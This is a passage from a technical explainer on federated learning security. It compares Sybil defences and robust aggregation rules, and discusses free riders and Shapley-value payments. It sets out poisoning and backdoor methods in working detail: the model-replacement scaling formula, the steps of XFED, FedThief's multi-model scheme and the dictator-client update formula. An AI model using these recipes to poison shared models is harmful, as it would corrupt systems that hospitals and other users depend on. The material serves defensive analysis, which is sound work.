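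FoolsGold withstood identical Sybils even when they made up 60% of the participants, but it failed when each of five Sybils added its own random noise. The noise lowered the expected similarity between Sybils from 1 to 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were more similar than that, because the hospitals were all learning the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold penalised them instead. The Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464. The test may be slightly unfair to FoolsGold, because Tertulino and colleagues left out its extra weight for influential parameters. But that feature might not have helped much, because the Sybils added noise to every parameter.

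No single amount of noise defeated every defence. With ten Sybils, smaller amounts left FoolsGold unharmed at 0.893 but still reduced the median to 0.500. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose the amount of noise accordingly.

### What the credential check did

The credential check verifies who sent an update and doesn't assess its contents. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, first confirms that a hospital exists and is licensed. It then signs an expiring digital credential that links the hospital to a cryptographic key. In every round, the hospital uses its key to register a short fingerprint of its update, and the server accepts only updates that match a registered fingerprint. An outsider therefore can't submit an update in a hospital's name or replace one that the hospital has registered.

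The system rejected all 15,785 submissions that Sybils made during training. The model's AUC was the same at every share of Sybils, whether they sent identical, varied or label-flipping updates. The design guaranteed this outcome if the software had no faults and the issuer was honest. The experiment confirmed that the software worked, but it didn't test how hard it is to get a credential with forged documents or a bribe, which is how a determined attacker would probably try to get in.

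The check also gave no protection against hospitals that already had credentials. Tertulino and colleagues ran three tests in which the largest hospital reversed the outcomes in its own records. With plain averaging, the mean AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746. The runs varied widely, with two ending at 0.886 and 0.874 and the other at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals reversed their outcomes, the mean AUC fell to 0.411.

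Using the median after the credential check solved this problem. The AUC was 0.894 with one dishonest hospital and 0.893 with two, and it was also 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. The two methods work well together because the check keeps Sybils from becoming a majority and the median limits the influence of a dishonest minority.

The evidence for the combination is still limited. The ten hospitals were created by splitting one hospital system's records, and the tests with dishonest hospitals had only three runs each. The dishonest hospitals also reported their true numbers of examples and didn't try to evade the median. The arithmetic behind the credential check applies to any federation, but the exact AUC values may differ in other federations.

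### Certificates without a blockchain

Tertulino and colleagues' system keeps its list of authorised hospitals on a blockchain, a record that many computers store and check jointly. They acknowledge that ordinary certificates would exclude Sybils just as well. The same issuer could give each hospital a certificate like those websites use, and the server could require it when the hospital connects. This arrangement, called mutual TLS, adds milliseconds of delay and almost no cost.

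The blockchain version costs more. At the assumed prices, one round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or about $2,800 for 100 rounds. Using a network that processes transactions separately and posts summaries to Ethereum would cost about $0.14 per round, before some additional fees. On an Ethereum test network, confirming a transaction took a median of 10.6 seconds, twice as long as a hospital's local training.

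In return, a blockchain lets every member check which hospitals the issuer authorised and which updates the system accepted. With certificates alone, that information is in the operator's own logs. Hospitals that all trust the operator don't need a blockchain, but it is useful to those that don't trust any single operator. It doesn't prove that the server averaged the accepted updates correctly.

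### Choosing an admission rule

An operator can also admit devices instead of institutions, charge for entry, or let anyone join, but an attacker can exploit each choice in a different way.

| Admission rule | What it costs | Whom it excludes | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Almost nothing | Nobody | Running emulators or opening more accounts |
| Device attestation | Dependence on the phone's maker or another attestation service | Owners of devices that the service doesn't approve | Buying many phones, or infecting other people's |
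| Institutional credentials | Staff time to check documents and cancel old credentials | Individuals, and institutions that the issuer doesn't recognise | Deceiving the issuer, stealing a key or corrupting a member |
| Fees or deposits | Money from every honest participant | Those who can't or won't pay | Paying for several identities |

Open registration is hard to justify if the finished model matters. An operator that still wants it has to rely on examining updates, and the hospital study gives little reason to trust that defense once Sybils can outnumber honest clients.

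Device attestation suits phones because it doesn't require their owners to identify themselves. The phone produces a signed statement about its hardware and software, and the operator checks it with the company that supports the device. Google chose this method for its Android federation because it wanted phones to take part anonymously (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, 2019). *Project Florida* (2023) also uses attestation, with built-in support for Google's and Huawei's services.

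If attestation works as intended, it stops the emulators that MPAF relies on. But it doesn't limit how many phones one person can use, so someone with 1,000 genuine phones still has 1,000 identities. The Google engineers mention "content farms" that steer a model with uncompromised phones, but leave that problem open. The attacker must still buy the phones, which makes each identity far more expensive than an emulated one.

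Attestation can also cover the training itself. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats (2025)* describes a design in which the server sends each client a new random number at the start of a round. The client includes the number in a signed report on how its training program ran, so it can't reuse a report from an earlier round. The server rejects the update if the report shows that the program departed from its permitted steps. This makes it harder for malware to alter the program or its result, but it doesn't ensure that the training data is true. Fung and colleagues note that a trusted program will produce a harmful update if someone gives it false examples.

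Fees, deposits and computing puzzles all have the weakness Douceur identified, because they limit identities by the attacker's resources. Suppose each of ten hospitals pays a deposit of $50,000. An attacker who wants half the weight in an unweighted average needs ten more identities and therefore $500,000, which might be a small sum for a competitor. If nobody detects the attack, the attacker gets the money back. The operator must also hold all the deposits at the same time, since an early refund would let the attacker reuse the money for another identity.

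Joining fees and computational puzzles suit phones even less. Few people would pay to help train a keyboard model, and a puzzle that a cheap phone can solve overnight would be easy for a rented server. Fees make more sense alongside an identity check, where a known company risks losing its deposit if the other members can prove misconduct.

A group of hospitals, banks or drug companies should normally use institutional credentials. Its members probably know each other, so the extra work is modest. They must also decide what counts as one member. A company that owns twelve hospitals could ask for one certificate or twelve, and if the federation has ten other members, twelve certificates would give it a majority. The issuer must therefore check who owns each applicant as well as whether it is licensed.

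The members must also agree on who issues the credentials. An outside licensing body, or a rule requiring several members to approve each newcomer, keeps the server's operator from admitting Sybils of its own. The issuer needs a quick way to cancel a stolen credential, and the server must check for cancellations in every round.

Identity checks have a clear advantage over FoolsGold and the median because the server doesn't need to read individual updates. It can check who sent an update while secure aggregation hides the contents. But the certificate doesn't verify the numbers in the update, so a licensed hospital can still overstate its number of examples.

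## Choosing an aggregation rule that limits poisoned updates

A licensed hospital or a genuine phone can still send harmful updates. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one update can move the global model. Other aggregation rules do, but they discard some of what honest clients contribute. An attacker who stays within the range of honest updates can get past all of them.

### What an admitted attacker can do

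An attacker can poison a client's data or its update. In data poisoning, the client runs the normal training program on falsified examples, such as scans of tumours labelled as healthy. In model poisoning, the attacker rewrites the update itself. This requires control of the client's software, but it allows changes that false data can't produce. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can set it to a million.

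Some attackers want to make the model worse for everyone, and a small loss can be enough. If a model could reach 85% accuracy and an attack holds it at 80%, the operator may believe that 80% is the best the data allows, while a competitor benefits from the difference. Others flip labels to cause one particular mistake, such as reading 1s as 7s. Attackers can also target fairness. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which some malicious clients swap a sensitive attribute such as gender in their records, so that the model treats the groups differently, while others add noise to lower its accuracy.

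A backdoor makes a model misbehave on certain inputs without changing its ordinary behaviour. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the input later, because the stripes or the words occur naturally. The researchers imagine a self-driving car that reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Other backdoors respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to a picture.

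### How one client can replace the global model

A client that only trains on backdoor examples has little effect, because averaging dilutes its update and later rounds overwrite what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame the dilution with a method they called model replacement.

Suppose $m$ clients with equal weights take part in a round, and client $k$ sends the update $u_k$. The new global model is

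$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k.$$

The attacker is client $m$. It trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor, and it wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $X$. Solving for its own update gives

$$u_m = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} u_k \;\approx\; m\,(X - w_t).$$

The attacker can't see the other updates, but late in training they mostly cancel each other out, so it can ignore their sum. Multiplying its change by $m$ then undoes the server's division by $m$. If a parameter is 5, the attacker wants 6 and the round has ten clients ($m = 10$), it sends a change of 10. If the other nine updates add up to 0.2, the parameter becomes 6.02.

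Under FedAvg, the attacker divides its change by its share of the declared examples. A client that claims nine tenths of the examples therefore needs to multiply its change by only 1.11, so its update hardly stands out.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 clients and a word predictor with 83,293 Reddit users. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Data poisoning in one round failed completely. When the attacker took part repeatedly in the image task, the attack worked as well with 1% of the clients under the attacker's control as data poisoning did with 20%. One update could also plant ten word backdoors at once, each at least 90% successful.

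Honest updates are large at the start of training, so they soon overwrite a backdoor inserted then. Backdoors inserted in the last part of training lasted much longer, especially those triggered by a sentence that few honest users type.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than a slower attack in which several malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds. An update multiplied by 100 is also easy to limit because a simple check of its length can detect it.

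### Four rules that limit one client's influence

Researchers call a client that may send anything at all "Byzantine", and most of the protections below come from work on Byzantine failures.

- **Median.** The server takes the middle value of each parameter, as in the hospital study.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, it discards a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest.
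- **Krum.** It treats each update as a point in space and adds up the squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of attackers the operator expects. The update with the smallest total becomes the result, and the server ignores all the others. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them.
- **Norm clipping.** As in differential privacy, it shortens long updates, here by multiplying each update $u$ by $\min(1, \tau/\lVert u \rVert)$ for a chosen limit $\tau$, and then averages.

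Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for a single parameter. The first four values, from honest clients, average 1.0. The last column of the table gives accuracy without any attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 clients.

| Rule | Result | Attackers it tolerates | Accuracy without attack |
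|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.2 | None | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | Up to the fraction trimmed at each end, which must be below half | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | $f$, if there are more than $2f + 2$ clients | 46.9% |
| Norm clipping, $\tau = 1.0$ | 0.58 | No fixed share; the damage grows with the number of attackers | 86.6% |

Suppose five clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20, the last of which is poisoned. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values, −20 and 1.1, and averages the other three to get about 0.97. Krum, set to tolerate one attacker, adds up the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest total. It selects 1.0, whose total is 0.01, while the total for −20 is about 878. Clipping each update to a magnitude of at most 1.0 changes 1.1 to 1.0 and −20 to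 −1.0, so the sum is 2.9 and the average is 0.58.

Clipping seems to do badly here because the attacker is one of only five clients. Its clipped value of −1.0 weakens the step by 42%, although the step keeps the right direction. In a round of 5,000 phones, replacing one honest 1.0 with −1.0 would move the average by only 0.0004. Clipping therefore suits large federations, provided that the operator also caps the number of examples a client can declare. Otherwise an attacker can keep its update within the clipping limit but claim a huge weight.

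The trimmed mean and Krum depend on a correct guess about the number of attackers. If two attackers send −20 and three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, removing one value from each end leaves −20, 0.9 and 1.0, which average −6.03. The median of all five values is still 0.9. In a very small federation, these rules can tolerate few attackers, if any. Krum needs at least five clients to allow for one attacker, so its guarantee would not apply to an alliance of four cancer centres.

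The limits apply to each round separately. If a fifth of all phones are malicious and the server selects ten at random, at least half of those ten will be malicious in about one round in 30. The median can fail in such a round even though the attackers are a small minority overall.

Tolerating attackers also doesn't mean removing their influence. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the trimmed mean for $m$ clients that each hold $n$ examples, with a fraction $\alpha$ of them malicious. Under its assumptions, the error is roughly proportional to

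$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

Recruiting more honest clients shrinks the last term directly, but it shrinks the first term only by lowering the attackers' share. If that share stays the same, the first term shrinks only when each client has more data. This is a disadvantage when the clients are phones with a few dozen examples each.

The number of parameters also affects the choice of rule. An attacker who shifts every parameter by a harmless-looking 0.01 moves a model of 4,950,544 parameters, the size of Google's early word predictor, by a total distance of about 22. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows formally that, under weak assumptions about the data, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters (about 2,225 for the word predictor).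 The best possible rules avoid that growth. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the median and the trimmed mean for models with few parameters because they are simple and fast.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

Most of these rules work best when honest clients send similar updates, but non-IID data makes their updates differ. Suppose the fifth client in the example is an honest hospital that treats a rare disease and sends 5. The median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.03, the same as if the hospital had sent 500. The global model learns almost nothing about the disease, and the server can't detect from the numbers that it has discarded useful information.

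Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this loss on the word predictor with no attacker present, and found 19.3% accuracy with averaging and 16.2% with the median. Krum's 46.9% in the table has the same cause, since one client's update can't represent 1,000 different clients. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, reached 86.2%. The loss varies from task to task, and in the hospital simulation described earlier the median did slightly better than averaging.

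Krum selects one client's update instead of averaging them all, which can help an attacker. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, honest updates were widely scattered, with the current global model near their centre. An attacker that controlled a tiny fraction of the clients submitted backdoored models close to that centre and to each other, and Krum was very likely to select one. The attacker didn't need to scale up its updates, because no averaging would dilute them. Krum also harms privacy, because the change in the global model reveals the selected client's update to everyone who receives the model.

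An aggregation rule can discard only part of a suspicious update, so that an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes something. *FedSurrogate* (2026) replaces only the layers where a backdoor is likely to concentrate, using the same layers from the most similar trusted client, and keeps the rest.

The server can also change the rule as conditions change. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, found that no fixed rule was best in all their tests. Their server chooses among averaging, the median and Krum in each round and learns from how the choice affects the model's performance on a small validation set. This selection process gives attackers something else to manipulate, and it requires the server to hold suitable data.

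### Attacks that stay within the honest range

An attacker gains nothing by sending −20 instead of 0.9, because both give a trimmed mean of 0.97. No rule can reject that 0.9 without also rejecting the honest client that sent the same number. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every parameter and every round. Li and colleagues point out that skewed data allows a larger shift.

To use this room, the attacker has to know how much honest updates vary. Earlier attacks usually let malicious clients pool their data or even see honest clients' updates. XFED, the attack that Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, needs neither. Each infected device works alone, without knowing which rule the server uses:

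1. It trains normally and obtains a local model, a list of parameters $\phi$.
2. It computes the direction $\psi = -\phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$, which points from that model towards zero.
3. It looks at how each parameter of the global model has changed from round to round. It takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting list is the distance $\mu$.
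4. It sends $\phi + \mu\psi$.

If a local model has the parameters (3, 4) and $\mu$ is 1, the device sends (2.4, 3.2). Infected devices all make nearly the same change without communicating, because all local models start the round from the same global model. A device can't see the honest updates, so it uses the history of the global model instead. When honest clients' updates differ a lot, the global model tends to change more each round, and the attacker can safely shift its own updates further.

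In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy without an attack and how many percentage points the attack took off it. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | Points lost | CIFAR-10, no attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 94.6 | 12.2 | 82.4 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 15.2 | 80.4 | 51.2 |
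| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 12.5 | 81.6 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 7.4 | 80.2 | 8.8 |

Several more elaborate defences did much worse than the median on MNIST, and five of them failed when only 5% of clients were malicious. FLTrust did best. Its server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and measures how closely the direction of each client's update matches that of the server's update. FLTrust's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the server's dataset. On shopping records, it fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the classes in that dataset were less balanced.

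Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for operators who can collect trusted data, and Multi-Krum for those who can't and expect fewer than 20% of clients to be malicious. Their evidence is limited because most of the tests gave every client similar data, and none used plain norm clipping, which needs the least computation of the four rules. The attack also worked in a simulation of 50,000 clients with 500 in each round, but it required 10,000 infected devices.

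### Whether attackers can control enough clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that such numbers are unrealistic. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% of clients would be 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker might poison the data on 0.1% of phones and take over the training software on 0.01%. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their assumed $25 each. The attacker must also avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Someone able to do all that could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

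They tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, and reported surprisingly little damage even with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% poisoned their updates. On shopping records, poisoned data had almost no effect, but poisoned updates lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwritten characters, the paper gives inconsistent figures for poisoned updates, a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another.

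Averaging lost nine points when one client in 10,000 was malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it is highly robust. That conclusion also depends on small rounds. With 0.01% of clients malicious, a round of 50 includes at least one of them about 0.5% of the time, so the model has long periods to recover. A round of 5,000, at the upper end of what production systems use, would include at least one about 39% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that larger rounds help an attacker against averaging, since one malicious update is enough to wreck the model.

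The case for simple protections is much stronger. With clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy did not fall with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, and it fell by less than five points with clipping. Clipping takes a single pass over each update, while Krum compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients, there are about 12.5 million pairs, and each update may contain millions of numbers.

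For institutions, the researchers argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely. They therefore tested only false records from the institutions' own users, such as bank customers, and found no effect on a federation of 50 members. The test did not cover dishonest members. In the hospital simulation described earlier, one hospital in ten did considerable damage by reversing its own labels.

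Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the view that plain averaging is enough, but the two teams mostly disagree about the share of clients an attacker can control. Controlling 20% is implausible in a large phone federation that verifies its devices. In a federation of five hospitals, one dishonest member is already 20% and has nobody to coordinate with. The XFED results are therefore more relevant to small federations than to the phone federation in the researchers' own scenario.

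### How well backdoors work in realistic conditions

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined backdoors under realistic conditions. The researchers simulated 100 clients and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server selected ten clients at random in each round and used FedAvg with no protection. The clients had uneven data, devices of different speeds and unreliable connections, so some updates never arrived. The researchers ran six attacks on up to six datasets of images, text and tables. They measured each backdoor's average success over the last tenth of training, how much that success varied, and how much the backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy.

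Under idealised conditions, with identical devices and evenly mixed data, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under realistic conditions the results diverged:

- On hospital discharge records, a backdoor for rare, unusual inputs remained effective, while the three other attacks tested there achieved little.
- On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would have noticed.
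- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker. The study concludes that published research substantially overstates the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat.

Two calculations support its criticism of earlier work. Some attacks assume that at least four of the ten clients in a round are malicious. To achieve this in 99% of rounds, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients by the study's estimate, or 69 by an exact count. Other attacks assume that a malicious client takes part in five rounds in a row. For one client and five given rounds, the chance of this is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. This figure exaggerates the difficulty for an attacker with several clients. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, about 67% of rounds include at least one of them, and the chance that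 five given consecutive rounds all do is about 13%.

Model replacement did poorly on both kinds of tables, but that result means little because the attack depends on multiplying updates, which Chen and colleagues ruled out. They argued that multiplying updates visibly lowers ordinary accuracy, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found no such loss when they attacked late in training. The 2026 study also reports no results for attacks on overall accuracy, so it can't settle the argument about plain averaging. Nor does it compare protections.

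Clipping makes backdoors harder to plant but doesn't prevent them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added clipping and noise to rounds of 1,000 clients, and the attack still worked for some sentences when 50 of the clients were malicious. Five of the ten test sentences needed updates longer than the clipping limit of 15, so clipping weakened those most. Sentences with rare words need shorter updates. With the same settings, teaching the model to end "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious" took an update half as long as teaching it to end "pasta from Astoria is" with the same word. Limits tight enough to stop every backdoor also made the model clearly worse at its main task.

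### Matching the rule to the federation

A federation of phones should clip updates and cap the example counts that clients declare. Both add little overhead, and differential privacy requires clipping anyway. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was also highly effective against data poisoning meant to lower accuracy. The median and Krum would add little protection, because attackers who pass a device check are unlikely to make up more than a tiny share of clients.

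A federation of five or more institutions has more reason to use the median or the trimmed mean, since each member has enough weight to do serious harm under averaging or clipping. Its members can train with each rule on data they trust and compare the results, especially for rare conditions. If the median loses too much accuracy, they can use the trimmed mean and remove as many values at each end as there could plausibly be dishonest members. With three or four institutions, either rule can withstand one attacker but not two, so a trusted reference dataset for FLTrust is more useful.

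Operators may have to build the aggregation rule themselves. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, and 11 of them offer no protection against poisoning. The other three offer Krum, and two of those also offer a related rule called Bulyan. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, Krum was among the least accurate rules on uneven data.

### What to monitor, and why accuracy is not enough

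Haque and colleagues choose a rule using three figures: how much the updates vary in length, how similar they are to each other on average, and how long the averaged update is. A server that can read individual updates can compute all three, but under secure aggregation it can compute only the third. One very long update immediately raises the first figure, but an attacker can avoid this by giving its update the average honest length, as one of the attacks in their experiments does.

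The operator can also test each new global model and should break accuracy down by class and by group, for example by comparing how often the model correctly identifies sick men and sick women. Chen and colleagues also advise watching for unusual swings between rounds, because many backdoors in their tests were unstable. A slow attack on overall accuracy is harder to notice without a baseline, such as a model that a member has trained alone.

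None of these tests can rule out a backdoor. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images, and only 21 show cars with racing stripes. A model that classifies all 21 as birds loses at most 0.035 percentage points of accuracy over the whole collection, far less than the normal variation between rounds. If the trigger is an object that only the attacker owns, the test set contains no examples of it, so measured accuracy does not drop. A large network has enough spare capacity to learn such an exception without getting worse at anything else.

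To find a backdoor directly, the operator has to guess the trigger, so a test that finds nothing covers only the inputs tried. A keyboard maker, for example, can check what its model suggests after sentences about brands, politicians and banks, and compare the suggestions with those of earlier versions. A sudden preference for one company's name would justify a closer look. The maker should keep earlier versions in any case, so that it can go back to one.

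## Detecting participants who contribute little or lie about their data

Robust aggregation limits the harm one update can do, but it doesn't stop participants from sending empty updates. A company that wants a model trained on its competitors' data can join a federation, send empty updates and download the model. Other participants may damage the shared model so that their own is better by comparison, or exaggerate their contribution to collect a larger payment.

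### Returning the model unchanged

A free rider receives the global model without contributing real training. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analysed the simplest kind, which sends back the model it has just received along with an invented number of examples. If free riders declare a share $s$ of all the examples, and $\bar{w}_{t+1}$ is the average of the honest clients' models, FedAvg produces

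$$w_{t+1} = (1-s)\,\bar{w}_{t+1} + s\,w_t.$$

The free riders shorten every step but don't change its direction, so training can still end at the model the honest clients would have reached alone. Suppose honest training halves the distance between a parameter and its best value in each round. Without free riders, less than 1% of the distance remains after 7 rounds. If free riders hold half the weight, each round closes only a quarter of the remaining distance, and getting that close takes 17 rounds. If they hold nine tenths, it takes 90 rounds.

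Fraboni and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the training error, that even with free riders the model converges on average to the honest clients' model. Its random variation increases with the share of examples that the free riders declare. In one experiment, five honest clients trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, alongside free riders who made up about 15%, 50% or 90% of the participants. Final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs with only honest clients, even at 90%, although training was then too slow to finish in the planned number of rounds.

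Honest clients therefore lose computing time and, if they use differential privacy, spend more of their privacy budget on the extra rounds. They may also lose a trade secret. Fraboni and colleagues point out that a model trained on scarce data can be valuable, and that its owners may want to sell access to it online without giving anyone a copy. The free rider gets a full copy, which it can sell or search for traces of the other members' data.

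A server that can read individual updates will easily notice when a participant returns the model unchanged. The free rider can hide this by adding random noise. In the experiments, the free rider estimated how much noise to add from the global model's first change, then reduced the noise in later rounds because honest updates would also shrink. The proof of convergence still holds, though the result varies somewhat more.

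### Copying other clients' progress

A free rider can also pass off the other participants' training as its own. If a parameter of the global model rose from 5 to 5.2 in the last round, the free rider reports that its own training raised it from 5.2 to 5.4. The false report looks plausible because it repeats a change that real training produced.

*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) presents S2-WEF, a detector for such copies. Each client must report how often each weight in the model's second-to-last layer changed by more than the average during local training. The server works out what a copier would report, then looks for clients whose reports are close to that or far from everyone else's. It judges each round separately, since a client may train honestly at first and stop later, for example after a budget cut.

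In the main tests, one of ten clients stopped training in the third round. Nakamura measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 if the detector flags every free rider and no other client. S2-WEF scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. An earlier detector scored zero against copying in some of the same settings.

The detector did worse when every client was honest, wrongly flagging clients in 8.8% of checks on income records and 9.7% on small photographs, or nearly one of the ten clients per round. One likely reason is that the detector sets one of its thresholds just below the highest score, so the most unusual client always exceeds it. If the errors were independent, an honest client would have a 99% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 50 rounds.

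S2-WEF leaves a flagged client's update out of the average but still sends that client the next global model, so a free rider loses nothing by being caught. The detector also relies on the clients' own reports, and Nakamura acknowledges that a client could train honestly for a while and learn to forge them.

### Damaging the shared model while keeping a better one

Poisoning normally hurts the attacker too, because it receives the same damaged model as everyone else. Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, describe malicious clients that avoid this by keeping several models:

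1. A "malicious" model follows the global model and serves only to produce poisoned updates for the server.
2. A private model trains on the attacker's own data, and the attackers share their honest gradients with each other.
3. An "error" model follows the poisoned updates, to estimate the damage they do.
4. A small classifier combines the predictions of all three. The attacker trains it on data it has held back, then uses the combined predictions to improve the private model.

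Zhang and Ye simulated 50 clients with equal, evenly mixed shares of the data and made 10 or 20 of them malicious. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging. Without an attack, the shared model reached 61.3%.

| Poisoning method | Malicious clients | Shared model | Attackers' combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIE (small, consistent shifts) | 20% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| LIE | 40% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
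| Min-Sum (stays close to honest updates) | 20% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Min-Sum | 40% | 38.8% | 56.0% |

The attackers' model beat the other members' model in all but one of the main CIFAR-10 tests, and in that one the two were practically equal. But in all of these tests, including those with the median and Multi-Krum, the attackers got a worse model than they would have by cooperating honestly. FedThief therefore makes sense only for a participant that cares more about its lead over competitors than about accuracy. On two easier image datasets, the lead was below one percentage point whenever 20% of clients were malicious, and sometimes negative.

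Much of the attackers' success also came from pooling their gradients, which let twenty attackers effectively train on 40% of the federation's data. In the last setting in the table, their private model alone reached 50.2%, so what they took from the federation added about six points. A single dishonest company in a group of five would have no partners to pool with. The honest clients fared worst, and with 40% attackers they often ended up with a less accurate model than they could have trained alone.

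### Erasing everyone else's contribution

Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe "dictator" clients, which cancel what the others have contributed. The dictator keeps a private model $\hat\theta_t$ trained only on its own data. The difference between this model and the global model $\theta_t$ reveals the sum of the other clients' gradients in the last round. If $g(\hat\theta_t)$ is the dictator's own gradient and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, the dictator sends

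$$M_t = g(\hat\theta_t) - \frac{\hat\theta_t - \theta_t}{\eta}.$$

Suppose a parameter is 6 in the private model and 4 in the global model, the learning rate is 0.1 and the dictator's own gradient is −5. The dictator sends −5 − 20 = −25. The server subtracts a tenth of this from 4 and gets 6.5, which is the private model's next value. The honest clients' new gradients then move the parameter away from this value, but the dictator cancels them in the next round, so only the honest clients' contributions from the last round remain in the global model.

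The researchers tested this with five clients that each held two of the ten handwritten digits. Whichever client was the dictator, the global model correctly recognised between 94% and nearly 100% of that client's digits and none of the others. The zero scores are partly due to this extreme split, since a model trained on only two digits can't recognise the other eight. The attack also assumes that every client sends a single gradient in every round and that the server adds them up without any limit.

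The dictator gains no accuracy, because it ends up with roughly the model it could have trained alone. Alipour and Amiri suggest that a client might do this for money, in a federation that pays clients according to their influence on the global model. A server with test images of all ten digits would detect this, since accuracy would fall to about 20%. Clipping stopped a single dictator in their tests, but three dictators among five clients still dominated the model. When all five clients tried to be dictators, the model's error grew rapidly and no client got a useful model.

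### Measuring what each client adds

The server can use test data to score each client's model separately, or to measure how much worse the global model becomes without that client (leave-one-out). Both methods need test data that represents all the clients, which a server often lacks.

Suppose clients A and B hold copies of the same records and client C holds different ones. A model trained on A's or B's data, or on both, scores 30 points above guessing. C's data alone gives 20 points, and C's data together with A's, B's or both gives 44. Leave-one-out gives A and B no credit, because removing either one leaves the other's copy, and it gives C 14 points. But if the operator removed both A and B as useless, the score would fall from 44 to 20.

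The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the clients join one at a time. It averages what each client adds over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 20 |
| Average | 14 | 14 | 16 |

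The averages add up to 44, so they account for the whole improvement. However, the calculation needs a score for every possible group of clients. Three clients form seven groups, ten form 1,023 and twenty form more than a million, so large federations have to approximate the averages.

Shapley values can also reward fake identities. If B didn't exist, A would earn 27 points and C 17. If B is a Sybil that A created with a copy of A's data, A earns 14 points under each identity, for a total of 28, and C earns 16. A federation that pays by Shapley value therefore needs identity checks too.

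### Why honest clients with rare data score badly

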